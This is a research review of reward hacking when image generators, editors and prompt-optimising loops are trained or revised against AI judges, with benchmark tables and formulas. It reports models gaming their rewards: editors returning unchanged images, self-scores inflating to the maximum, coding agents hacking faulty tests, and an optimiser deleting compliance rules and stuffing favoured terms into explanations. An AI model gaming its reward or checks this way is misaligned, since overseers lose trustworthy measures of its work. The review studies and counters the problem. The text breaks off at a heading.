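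To find out why no reward prevented these defects, known as artifacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had labelled only one as containing artifacts. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. Aesthetic Score, another popular reward, scored the image with artifacts higher in 118 pairs. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59. It usually failed to register the artifacts, so a generator loses no reward for drawing a warped racket as long as the detector still recognises a racket.

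Their remedy is an extra reward, ArtifactReward, which chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and reads off the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

R = 1 / (1 + exp(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The judge's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure collects images that the judge gets wrong under the current wording, uses a language model to diagnose the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that produce judgments closest to the human labels. The initial question was a single line about unrealistic artifacts. The final version listed irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors,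 and included an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

This took only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not say whether those images were separate from the 202 test pairs, and any overlap would inflate the 80%. Even if the 80% is accurate, the judge errs on about one pair in five, and further training could exploit those errors.

Newer preference models have similar weaknesses. *AutoRubric-T2I* shows an image from a generator trained on HPSv3, a successor to HPS. The image received a high score even though it violated specific requirements in the prompt. A judge using a written rubric gave the same image high marks for surface appearance but low marks for the requested details and structure.

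### Did the pictures really get worse?

Hong and colleagues evaluated their trained models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, and a combined WiScore weights the three at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These are the results for the two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

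| Model and training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | WiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no RL | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, no RL | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised the WiScore in all five training set-ups at both sizes, mainly by improving realism. It usually lowered the aesthetic score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

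The smaller model's results weaken the claim of reward hacking. Training on HPS, the reward said to have made the pictures worse, improved every WISE score. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires optimisation to leave the true reward below its starting level, and if GPT-4o's scores stand in for the true reward, the 1B model does not meet it. The comparison with ArtifactReward shows only that HPS training left realism lower than it could have been.

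The larger 7B model gives better evidence of harm. HPS training lowered its consistency, realism and WiScore, and raised only its aesthetic score. On EvalAlign, another benchmark, HPS training made the pictures slightly less faithful at both sizes (from 0.764 to 0.757 at 1B and from 0.869 to 0.854 at 7B). Perhaps the 1B model's pictures were so poor to begin with that most changes that raised the HPS score also improved them, while the 7B model started closer to the point where raising the score stops improving the pictures. Two model sizes are too few to establish this explanation.

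All these benchmark scores come from AI judges, which may miss the same flaws as the rewards. Hong and colleagues inspected pictures themselves but did not have independent people rate the trained models. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines image reward hacking as rising scores with lower human ratings, so testing for it requires human raters.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), twelve expert evaluators compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), an open image generator, before and after training with an RL method called Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, but the evaluators judged the image quality to be worse than before. Training on OCR raised the accuracy of the lettering from 0.58 to 0.91, but the evaluators rated the pictures worse in both quality and aesthetics.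 These lower ratings are much stronger evidence of a fall in true quality than anything in the WISE table.

### A reward that keeps moving

Mao and colleagues then tried to stop the generator from outrunning its reward. They had noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, therefore keeps a set of reference images and compares their average score with the average for the generator's own pictures. If the generator's average is higher, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the reward model. Writing R for the reward model's estimate that a picture is a reference, x_ref for a reference image and x_gen for a generated one, retraining minimises the average of

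−log R(x_ref) − log(1 − R(x_gen)).

Retraining the reward model raises the scores of reference images and lowers those of generated images. A trick that previously earned points, such as extra saturation, now helps identify a picture as generated, so it loses points. The generator then trains against the revised reward, and the cycle repeats.

Adv-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore as Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82), but the evaluators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. OCR software has no weights to retrain, so Mao and colleagues supplemented the OCR reward with a term for similarity to a reference image. Both methods then achieved 0.91 accuracy on lettering, but the evaluators preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO in 85.3% of comparisons.

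Some bias remained even with the moving reward. The model trained with Adv-GRPO on PickScore beat the original SD3 on aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons but still lost some image quality. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose vision network not trained on human preference labels, and trained a small classifier on its output to tell reference images from generated ones. The resulting model beat SD3 on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons and also improved image quality and fit to the prompt. People preferred its image quality to that of the Flow-GRPO model in 93.5% of comparisons, even though its PickScore was lower (21.90 against 22.82).

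A common alternative is to penalise the generator for moving far from its original behaviour. This limits hacking but also limits improvement. With such a penalty, Flow-GRPO's PickScore reached only 21.84. Early stopping, which ends training before image quality collapses, has a similar drawback, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that it does not address the cause of hacking.

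Adv-GRPO's reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the reward measures resemblance to Qwen-Image's pictures, including any flaws. Qwen-Image's quality therefore roughly limits how good the results can get. Some of the improvement may come from imitating a better model, but probably not all of it, because the DINO version also won over 70% of comparisons on quality and aesthetics against ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A hack can also raise scores without triggering retraining, which starts only when the average score exceeds that of the references.

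### Editors that hand back the original

An image editor has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone, and these goals conflict. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called FIRM-Edit-8B to score them separately, from 1 to 5, as execution (E) and consistency (C). They then used the judge as the reward for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an openly released editor.

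The consistency rubric counts only changes that the instruction did not ask for. An exact copy of the input has none, so it should get the highest score for consistency and the lowest for execution. Training rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1. If 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the copy has a consistency score of C = 1 and an execution score of E = 0.

The initial reward was R = 0.5C + 0.5E, which gave the copy (C = 1, E = 0) 0.5. A mediocre edit (C = E = 0.5) earned the same score, no more than doing nothing. Preserving a picture is also much easier than editing it well. The editor learned to return images nearly identical to the input.

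Zhao and colleagues next shifted the weights to R = 0.4C + 0.6E. The copy now scores 0.4, against 0.5 for the mediocre edit. This helped, but a copy still earned something, and the editor became less careful about preserving the rest of the picture. Their final version multiplies the two scores:

R = E × (0.6 + 0.4C).

This gives the copy a score of 0 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0 and the mediocre edit a score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Consistency raises the score only if the editor has made some of the requested change.

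The editors trained on each reward scored as follows on GEdit-Bench, where an AI judge marks how well the edit follows the instruction and how good the picture looks:

| Reward in training | Reward for an unchanged copy | Instruction score | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | – | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 0.5C + 0.5E | 0.5 | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.4C + 0.6E | 0.4 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
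| E × (0.6 + 0.4C) | 0 | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The editor that had almost stopped editing got the highest score for picture quality, presumably because an untouched photograph has no editing defects. A developer who tracked only that score would have thought training was going well.

Multiplication gives an unchanged copy a score of zero, but it can still favor edits that damage the picture. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but ruins the rest of the picture (E = 1, C = 0) scores 0.6, while one that does half the job and preserves everything else (E = 0.5, C = 1) scores 0.5. The GEdit-Bench results show no sign that the editor exploited this. The zero for copying also depends on the judge detecting that nothing has changed. General-purpose judges often miss small changes, so Zhao and colleagues built FIRM-Edit's training data by having a model describe the differences between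 the two images before assigning scores. The trained judge's scores still differed from human scores by an average of 0.53 points for execution and 0.73 for consistency on the five-point scale.

The same team found a different hack in an image generator. When its only reward was a score for following the prompt, the generator handled long, detailed prompts properly, but for short prompts that only named objects, it drew black shadows of the objects. The new reward multiplied the prompt score by (0.4 + 0.6 × quality). A shadow with a perfect prompt score and zero quality now gets 0.4 instead of 1, so a proper picture scores higher.

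Not all editing rewards multiply their component scores. *R²LR* (November 2026) adds scores for four aspects of an edit, each with a fixed weight of 0.25. With a sum, an editor can still earn reward from the easy aspects while neglecting a hard one, though whether training leads to this depends on the model and the judge.

### Why weak judges fail in training

A better formula does not help if the scores going into it are wrong. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) tested how often multimodal judges agree with experts about image edits. Pairs of experts discussed and ranked edits from 11 editing models, producing 3,072 comparisons of prompt following, consistency or overall quality. A judge is right if it scores the edit the experts preferred strictly higher than the other.

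GPT-5 was right about overall quality in 75.5% of comparisons and GPT-4.1 in 70.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, was right in 62.1%, and in 43.5% on consistency. Ties count as errors, so the consistency figure may be below the 50% expected from guessing partly because the model gave both edits the same mark. Luo and colleagues then trained their own judges on scores written by GPT-4.1. The smallest, EditScore-7B, was right 65.9% of the time in a single pass and 72.7% when they averaged four passes. Averaging reduces random errors and probably also breaks many ties.

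These differences carried over to training. Without RL, the open editor OmniGen2 scored 6.28 overall on GEdit-Bench. Training with the smallest Qwen judge lowered this to 6.22, while training with the 72B one raised it to 6.42, though progress was unstable. Training with EditScore-7B, using four passes, raised it to 6.68, close to the 6.73 reached with the much more expensive GPT-4.1. Zhao and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they used the raw output probabilities of a 32B Qwen judge as the reward, with their editor's overall score falling from 7.54 to 4.06.

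The way these RL methods use scores helps to explain the failures. GRPO, the family of methods used for OmniGen2 and SD3, generates a group of candidates for the same input and converts each reward R into an advantage,

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes candidates with positive advantages, meaning those scored above the mean, more likely. If the judge overrates every candidate by the same amount, the error does no harm because it cancels when the formula subtracts the mean. If the judge gives all 12 candidates the same score, the editor learns nothing from them. Random scoring errors slow training, but if the judge consistently overrates some kinds of edits relative to others, the editor learns to produce more of them.

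*EditScore* includes an example of an error that training could exploit. An editor was told to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown. It removed the radiator but left the cat with severe orange artifacts, and the judge gave the result 22 out of 25. If a judge reliably overrates half-finished work, an editor can learn to do only the easy half of every instruction. The judge also made the opposite error, giving 0 out of 25 to a subtle edit for "Make the man handsome" because it detected no difference.

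Luo and colleagues conclude that the spread of a reward model's scores can matter more than the accuracy of the annotator that labeled its training data. They trained one reward model on labels from GPT-4.1 and another on labels from GPT-5, the more accurate annotator. The two reward models were almost equally accurate (63.7% and 63.8%), but the scores from the GPT-4.1 version were more spread out, and it produced the better editor (6.38 against 6.29). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the gap is small and comes from one pair of models.

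In that comparison, GPT-4.1 both supplied EditScore's training labels and scored the editors on GEdit-Bench. An editor that had learned to produce what GPT-4.1 in particular rates highly would therefore score well. GPT-5 ranked the same two editors in the same order, which is some reassurance, but the study has no human ratings of the trained editors comparable to those from Mao and colleagues' panel.

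### What is known about released products

The detailed evidence of reward hacking in image models comes mainly from research models trained partly to study the problem. It shows what happens when an open generator is trained hard against a known reward, but gives little indication of how often commercial image tools have the same faults.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) reports that some reward models encouraged the generator to add garbled text that nobody had requested. Its remedy is to add rewards that each target a known hack. For defects visible in a single picture, such as garbled text, a judge checks the picture directly. For gradual drift in the generator's output, the judge compares the picture with one made from the same prompt by a copy of the original model that training cannot change. But developers can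 write such rewards only for hacks they have already noticed, and *PAST* (August 2026) describes reward hacking in RL-trained image models as unresolved.

An AI judge can also rate a real product's output higher than people do. *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of 100 edits made by gpt-image-1, an OpenAI image model. Five people rated each edit on 12 factors using a seven-point scale, and GPT-5-mini rated the same edits. GPT-5-mini's average was higher than the human average on every factor. For preserving the identity of people and objects, its average was 6.52, compared with 5.33 for people. When the instruction was to change the number of objects, GPT-5-mini rated how well the edit matched the instruction at 5.20, compared with 3.44 for people, although only ten edits were of this type.

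Liu and colleagues regard the agreement as close, and most of the gaps are under one point. These gaps mean that a company relying on the judge would overestimate its users' satisfaction, most of all on the edits its product handles worst. They do not show that gpt-image-1 exploited anything, since nobody is known to have trained it against this judge. Older similarity metrics can be further off. In one example, where the instruction was to make a bird fold its wings, the edited picture scored 0.88 for CLIP similarity because the bird and the background looked much the same, but the multimodal judge gave it 1 out of 7 for following the instruction.

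## Can an image editor reliably judge its own work?

Image-editing agents can also use scores to revise their work on a single request, without any training. Any improvement then depends on whether the judge can tell a good edit from a bad one. In JarvisEvo, a research system from the Chinese company Tencent and Xiamen University, a single model edits photographs, scores its own edits and also learns from those scores during training.

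### The loop at run time

Most editing agents split the request into small edits, run a tool for the first one, score the result, and then either revise it or move on. In *IMAGAgent* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a planner breaks the request into edits that each make one visible change. For each edit, a controller writes a short program that calls tools, such as one that finds an object and another that repaints it. Three multimodal judges score the result from 0 to 10 and list what went right and wrong, and a language model merges their comments into one critique.

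If the average score is at least 7, the next edit starts from that picture. Otherwise the controller rewrites its program using the critique and starts again from the last accepted picture. After three failed attempts, the agent keeps the one with the highest score. In one example, an attempt to remove some power sockets distorted the picture and added a bottle. The critique listed both faults, and the agent switched to detecting the sockets and painting over them, which worked.

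On MagicBrush, a benchmark of editing sequences, 68% of edits passed on the first attempt and about 27% passed after revision. These figures measure only the judges' approval. CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the text is better evidence because it comes from outside the loop. It averaged 0.221 without feedback, 0.231 when the agent made three attempts and kept the one with the highest score, and 0.248 with the full critique. With that critique, the agent needed only 1.4 attempts on average, so knowing what was wrong helped more than extra attempts.

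An outside test found a smaller benefit. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EditAgent*, compared IMAGAgent with their own agent and several others, using the same editing models and judge for all of them. With the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, IMAGAgent raised the score after three rounds of editing from 47.64 to 49.78 out of 100, but used about ten times as much computation.

Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *EditRefiner*, built a loop that repairs finished edits. One model marks the flawed regions of the picture, another describes what is wrong with them, and an editor reworks those regions. An evaluator then scores visual quality (q), instruction following (f) and consistency with the original (c), and combines them as

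overall score = q^0.3 × f^0.4 × c^0.3.

The loop stops when this score no longer improves or after four rounds. It took 2.5 rounds on average.

The team trained these models on people's ratings and descriptions of flaws in about 15,000 edited images. EditRefiner raised the average scores of three leading editors by 6.5% to 9% on the team's own benchmark and by 2.5% to 5.5% on three outside benchmarks. The scales differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a larger gain on the team's benchmark because the evaluator that decides when the loop stops also supplies the final score. An edit that merely suits that evaluator's biases therefore counts as an improvement. The outside results are the better estimate, and they show that the loop also improves images by other judges' standards.

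### Mistakes that the loop repeats

A loop can correct a mistake only if the judge detects it and the agent has a tool that can fix it. To see how often these conditions hold, Xu, Wang and colleagues asked five professional retouchers to pick out the usable results from 600 sets of candidate edits. A general-purpose editor produced nothing usable in 256 of the sets (43%). Specialised tools, such as one for adjusting brightness, supplied a usable edit in 175 of those. More samples from the general editor did not make up the difference, so an agent that keeps retrying with the wrong tool will mostly keep failing.

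An AI judge's mistakes can cause an agent to leave a warped hand unfixed or redo a good edit. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) compared an AI judge with three people on 100 edits. The judge was more lenient than people about whether the edit carried out the instruction, with an average score of 3.43 out of 4 against their 2.84. It was stricter about whether the rest of the picture was preserved, with an average of 2.26 out of 3 against their 2.73. An agent that relied on this judge would tend to stop before an edit was complete and spend too much effort correcting side effects.

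The blind spots also depend on the type of edit. In the retouchers' sets, no judge was the most accurate on every type. Qwen3.8-27B, an open multimodal model, did well on style changes but was only about five points better than chance on changes to light and colour. Showing it all the candidates side by side raised its overall accuracy from 71.6% to 73.6%, but cut its accuracy from 65.0% to 36.8% on enhancement edits, where the correct result looks much like the original.

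Xu, Wang and colleagues helped the judge with those edits by giving it a record of each candidate, with a map of the changed pixels, close-ups, and measurements of brightness and colour. Accuracy rose to 80.3% on enhancement edits and 81.3% overall. All seven general-purpose judges they tested improved by 6 to 9 points. Code computed many of the entries, so part of the judgment no longer depended on what a model noticed.

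Repeated editing can also damage a picture that started out well. The same team gave an editor four attempts per request and compared refining one picture repeatedly with starting fresh from the original each time. Retouchers preferred the fresh starts in 102 cases and the refined picture in 28, with 14 ties. Small errors build up when an editor works on its own output, and a judge that looks only at the latest step may miss them. In one sequence, a request for more daylight removed the frosting that an earlier edit had added to a window. The agent detected this only because a separate check compared the picture with all the earlier requests.

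### Training one model as editor and judge

*JarvisEvo* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a policy will exploit a fixed reward model. The policy changes with every training update while the reward model's flaws stay the same, so further training gives the policy more chances to exploit them. Collecting more human preferences beforehand improves the reward model, but it remains fixed once RL begins. Mao and colleagues' Adv-GRPO method for image generators updates the reward with reference pictures. JarvisEvo uses the editor itself as the judge and updates the reward with scored examples.

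The model is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal model, that uses more than 200 tools in Adobe Lightroom, a photo-editing program. It writes a plan, adjusts some settings, looks at the new picture and continues for up to four steps. It then assesses the result in writing and scores it from 1 to 5. In one training example, the user wants a photo of a running dog to look cooler, softer and dreamier. After two steps, the edit is judged to have met every request but to look harsh and to have lost detail in the dog's fur, and it scores 2.16. In the next step, the harshness is traced to a strong "dehaze" setting, which adds contrast, and the setting is corrected.

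Before RL, the model learns to edit and evaluate from 150,000 worked examples. RL then alternates between an editor loop and an evaluator loop, with 10,000 examples for each.

In the editor loop, the model makes four attempts at the same request and scores each one. The reward for an attempt is

R_edit = R_format + R_tool + R_pref,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. R_format checks the layout of the output, and R_tool checks the names and settings of the tools. R_pref is the attempt's win rate, the share of the other attempts that it outscores. For attempt i out of G, with self-assigned score s_i,

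R_pref(i) = (number of other attempts j with s_i > s_j) / (G − 1).

Suppose the four scores are 4.7, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.9. The first attempt beats the other three and gets 1. The second beats two and gets 2/3. The last two beat none, since a tie is not a win, and get 0. Adding a point to every score would not change these results (setting aside the ceiling of 5).

The model writes its reasoning, its tool calls and the score it gives its own work as one stream of text. GRPO normally makes all the text in a successful attempt more likely, including the score, so the easiest way to succeed would be to write a higher number. Lin and colleagues prevent this by masking the self-evaluation, which leaves its text out of the training calculation. A successful attempt then reinforces only the reasoning and the tool calls.

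The evaluator loop trains the same model on edits that already have human-verified scores. The model reads the original photo, the request and the full record of the edit, and predicts the score. Its reward has a part for correct layout and a part for accuracy:

R_score = exp(−½ × (|s_pred − s_human| / 0.5)²) + ε,

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the reward above zero. An exact prediction earns about 1, a prediction that is off by half a point earns about 0.61, and one that is off by a full point earns about 0.14.

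### What the rewards block and what they leave open

Together, these measures work against general score inflation. Masking stops the editor loop from directly rewarding high numbers, and the evaluator loop penalises scores that are too generous. Win rates add less protection than the example suggests, because GRPO would cancel a uniform bonus anyway. Their main effect is to discard the size of the gaps between scores, so raising a winning attempt's score from 4.7 to 5.0 earns no extra reward.

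A bias in the evaluator's scores affects what the editor learns if it changes the order of the attempts. Suppose the evaluator gives strongly saturated pictures 0.2 points too much. The evaluator loop barely penalizes this, since a prediction that is off by 0.2 still earns 0.92. In the editor loop, 0.2 points are enough to lift a saturated picture from 4.0 to 4.2, above a better one at 4.1, so the editor learns to use more saturation.

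The evaluator loop can correct such a bias only if its examples reveal it. Those examples come from a dataset that existed before RL began, so they may contain nothing like a trick the editor discovers later. The evaluator also reads the editor's reasoning, which the masking does not cover, so an editor could in principle win by describing its edit persuasively. Showing the evaluator only the two pictures and the request would prevent this, but the evaluator would lose information about how the edit was made.

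The human-verified scores have a weakness too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted both the scores and the written assessments, and helped filter them. Three people then inspected each remaining example. Reviewers are likely to accept a plausible score even if they would have chosen a different one, so the labels probably still reflect some of Gemini's biases.

After RL, a final stage trains the model to correct its mistakes, using 5,000 examples from the editor loop. When one attempt has outscored another, Gemini 2.5 Pro explains what went wrong in the lower-scoring one, and the settings of the higher-scoring one become the correct answer. The scores come from the model itself, so its errors in judgment can end up in these examples as well.

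### What happened without the safeguards

Lin and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the method removed. The table gives the average pixel difference from a reference edit (lower is better) and an overall quality score from GPT-4o (higher is better).

| Training | Pixel error | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only (starting point) | 9.97 | 8.26 |
| Both loops, with masking | 8.25 | 8.54 |
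| No evaluator loop | 12.43 | 7.78 |
| No masking | 14.35 | 7.40 |
| No evaluator loop and no masking | 17.51 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores instead of the evaluator loop | 10.01 | 8.14 |
| Both loops, raw scores instead of win rates | 8.78 | 8.43 |

When the model lacked the evaluator loop, masking, or both, it ended up worse than it had started, while the scores it gave itself went up. With neither safeguard, its self-scores approached the maximum. This is strong evidence of reward hacking. It fits Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that optimisation leave true quality below its starting level. Pixel error, which doesn't rely on an AI judge, showed the same decline as GPT-4o's evaluation.

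The win rates fell as the self-scores rose, which suggests that the scores were bunching together, probably near the top of the scale, where they give the editor little guidance. Under the formula, each pair of attempts with different scores produces one win, so the average win rate is one half without ties and falls only when ties become more common. In the example above, one of the six pairs is tied and the average is 0.42.

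The Gemini row is relevant to the premise about fixed rewards. In that version, Gemini scored the editor's pictures, and the model learned to match those scores instead of human-verified ones. Early in training, the self-scores closely tracked those of the full method. Later they kept rising, but the edits were worse than the full method's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemini being a fixed judge with stable biases that the editor could learn. But the full method also used scores that people had checked, which could explain some of the gap.

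Letting a judge change during training does not automatically make it safer. Without the evaluator loop, JarvisEvo's judge still changes, because editing and judging share the same weights. That version did worse than the one with Gemini as a fixed judge (7.78 against 8.14). The judge seems to need continual correction towards human-checked scores. The ablations show how much the method depends on outside labels, although *JarvisEvo* describes it as self-improvement without external rewards.

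### How good the editor and the judge became

On the English half of the main benchmark, the finished JarvisEvo model had a pixel error of 7.82, compared with 11.54 for Nano-Banana, Google's commercial image editor. GPT-4o rated JarvisEvo slightly higher overall, at 8.77 to 8.59. The pixel comparison favours JarvisEvo because the benchmark's reference edits come from Lightroom settings and JarvisEvo uses Lightroom, whereas Nano-Banana generates a new picture. But Lightroom alone does not explain the lower error, since JarvisArt, an earlier agent that also uses it, had an error of 13.21.

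People's preferences are more persuasive evidence. In a study with 30 participants and 200 editing tasks, JarvisEvo had a 49% win rate, compared with 28% for Nano-Banana. This supports the claim that JarvisEvo retouches photographs well, but it is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because participants compared finished products, not versions without the safeguards.

The evidence on JarvisEvo's judging is weaker. On 200 test examples, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human-verified scores, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for a Qwen model of the same size without this training. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so JarvisEvo's scores may partly match Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts rather than human judgment.

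Even taken at face value, the linear correlation of 0.71 leaves plenty of errors for the editor to learn from. If both sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, a judge with this correlation would order about three in four pairs correctly. Four attempts at the same photo are usually closer in quality than four random examples, so the win rates in training may be less reliable than this estimate suggests.

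Tencent's team has published the *JarvisEvo* weights. The version presented at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, adds generative edits through Qwen-Image-Edit. All the results above come from benchmarks and a preference study, so the model's behavior with paying customers is unknown.

### Updating the judge on the editor's own work

RetouchIQ, another Lightroom agent, addresses the limits of JarvisEvo's fixed set of examples. Adobe Research's *Teaching an AI Agent to Retouch Photos* (2026) explains that reward models often learn from artificial bad edits, made by a program that changes a single setting such as colour temperature. Real editors adjust several settings at once, so their mistakes look different. RetouchIQ therefore trains its reward model on the editor's actual outputs and alternates between updating the editor and the reward model.

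*RetouchIQ* (2026), the paper on the system, found that this gave the reward model its highest accuracy on the editor's own work. The editor scored 7.51 for quality, compared with 6.89 when it trained against an off-the-shelf judge. Adobe Research describes the system as experimental and not part of any current product.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

*RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improves a judge without changing its weights, using about 100 examples in which people ranked several edits of the same picture. The judge works from a library that starts empty and gradually fills with written criteria and tool descriptions. Under one criterion, the judge should penalise visible seams and missing shadows but accept a surreal scene if the user asked for one. One tool has the judge read out all the text in a picture and check the spelling.

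In each round, the judge ranks about 70 of the examples. A controlling model based on Claude compares the rankings with people's choices, looks for the cause of each error in the judge's reasoning, and proposes adding, changing or removing an entry in the library. The proposal takes effect only if it raises accuracy on the other 30 or so examples. Only 8% of changes to the criteria passed this test, compared with 41% of changes to the tools. The library grew to 13 entries and then shrank to seven, while validation accuracy rose from 42.5% to 62.5%.

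Over 77 rounds, some proposals could pass such a small test by luck. Results on separate benchmarks show that much of the improvement was real. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, average accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.4%, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5. The averages are low because some tasks involve ranking three or four edits. On tasks with only two edits, the judge with the library was right 66.2% of the time and GPT-5 57.5%.

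JarvisEvo needs tens of thousands of scored examples and keeps updating its judge throughout RL. RewardHarness needs about 100, and its criteria are in plain language that a developer can read and correct. But Zhang and colleagues freeze the library once it is finished, so an editor trained against it has the kind of fixed reward Lin and colleagues warn about.

Zhang and colleagues tested RewardHarness as a training reward on a small open editor, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B. It raised the editor's overall score on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.32 to 3.52 out of 5, while EditReward, a conventional reward model built from 200,000 human comparisons, raised it to 3.45. They conclude that their reward avoids the hacking seen with conventional reward models.

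The scores for individual tasks make that conclusion doubtful. The editor improved most at adding objects (from 3.27 to 4.03) and changing backgrounds (from 3.47 to 4.22), but its score for removing objects fell from 2.90 to 2.19. With EditReward, it fell only to 2.58. The drop could be a side effect of learning other edits, or the judge may be overrating botched removals. A developer who noticed the problem could write a new criterion for removals, but it would take effect only if it raised accuracy on about 30 validation examples, few of which may involve removals.

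## What goes wrong when a loop optimises against an AI judge?

Image-editing agents revise pictures until an AI judge approves them. Similar loops revise essays, programs and prompts for other AI systems, often without changing any model's weights. A judge's mistakes matter more in a loop than in a one-off evaluation, because its scores determine which revisions the loop keeps.

### Reward hacking without training

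Two papers from 2024 showed that these loops can produce reward hacking without any training. Alexander Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite tweets to win more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic as well as more engaging. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score didn't measure, and tests whether the main score itself could become unreliable.

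The experiment used the same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as both author and judge. The judge commented on a college application essay and scored it from 1 to 10, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. The starting essays were 23 written by people. Three paid annotators scored each version using the judge's rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Much of the inflation therefore came from the history the author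 and judge shared, and a judge with a fresh context might avoid it. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays were rising again by the end.

*COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from faulty tests and found that even the latest ones did a considerable amount of reward hacking instead of defending their correct programs. An earlier study, reprinted in *SpecBench*, had agents repeatedly optimise code for speed or score. On KernelBench, a set of graphics-chip programs, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the proxy score without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%.

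A loop can also make work worse without reward hacking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a Gemini model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each one seven times using a judge's comments. A fixed formula measured how closely each version matched the correct table. On financial tables the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and on a second dataset it barely changed. Kim then replaced the judge's comments with a general request to improve the table. On the 99 tables completed both ways, the score fell by the same amount, so rewriting was enough to make tables worse even without the judge's comments.

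The judge itself failed at choosing between versions. Picking the best version of every financial table would have gained 0.019, but picking the one with the highest judge score (the earliest, if tied) lost 0.006. On the second dataset, the same rule recovered 28% of the possible gain. A judge accurate enough to compare two systems over hundreds of items may still be unable to rank eight similar versions of one item, which a loop needs it to do.

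### A field study of prompt optimisation

The most detailed account from production is Wahi (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which covers several months of running prompt-optimising loops. In the main loop, a model rewrites the prompt of an agent that reviews contracts or checks compliance, and the loop keeps the rewrite if the agent's score does not fall. A second loop rewrites the prompt of a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. Nine of the ten test suites involve legal or commercial documents, and the tenth involves code.

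Wahi records eleven kinds of failure in four classes: biased judges, faulty software or metrics around the judge, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking.

The clearest case of judge bias involved a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

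A wrong label did more damage. A program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a contract as compliant whenever its record lacked a certain piece of text, so it mislabelled an agreement that was missing mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

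In one case of reward hacking, the optimiser found that the AI judge favoured explanations that used certain terms, so it instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

### How deleting the rubric improved the score

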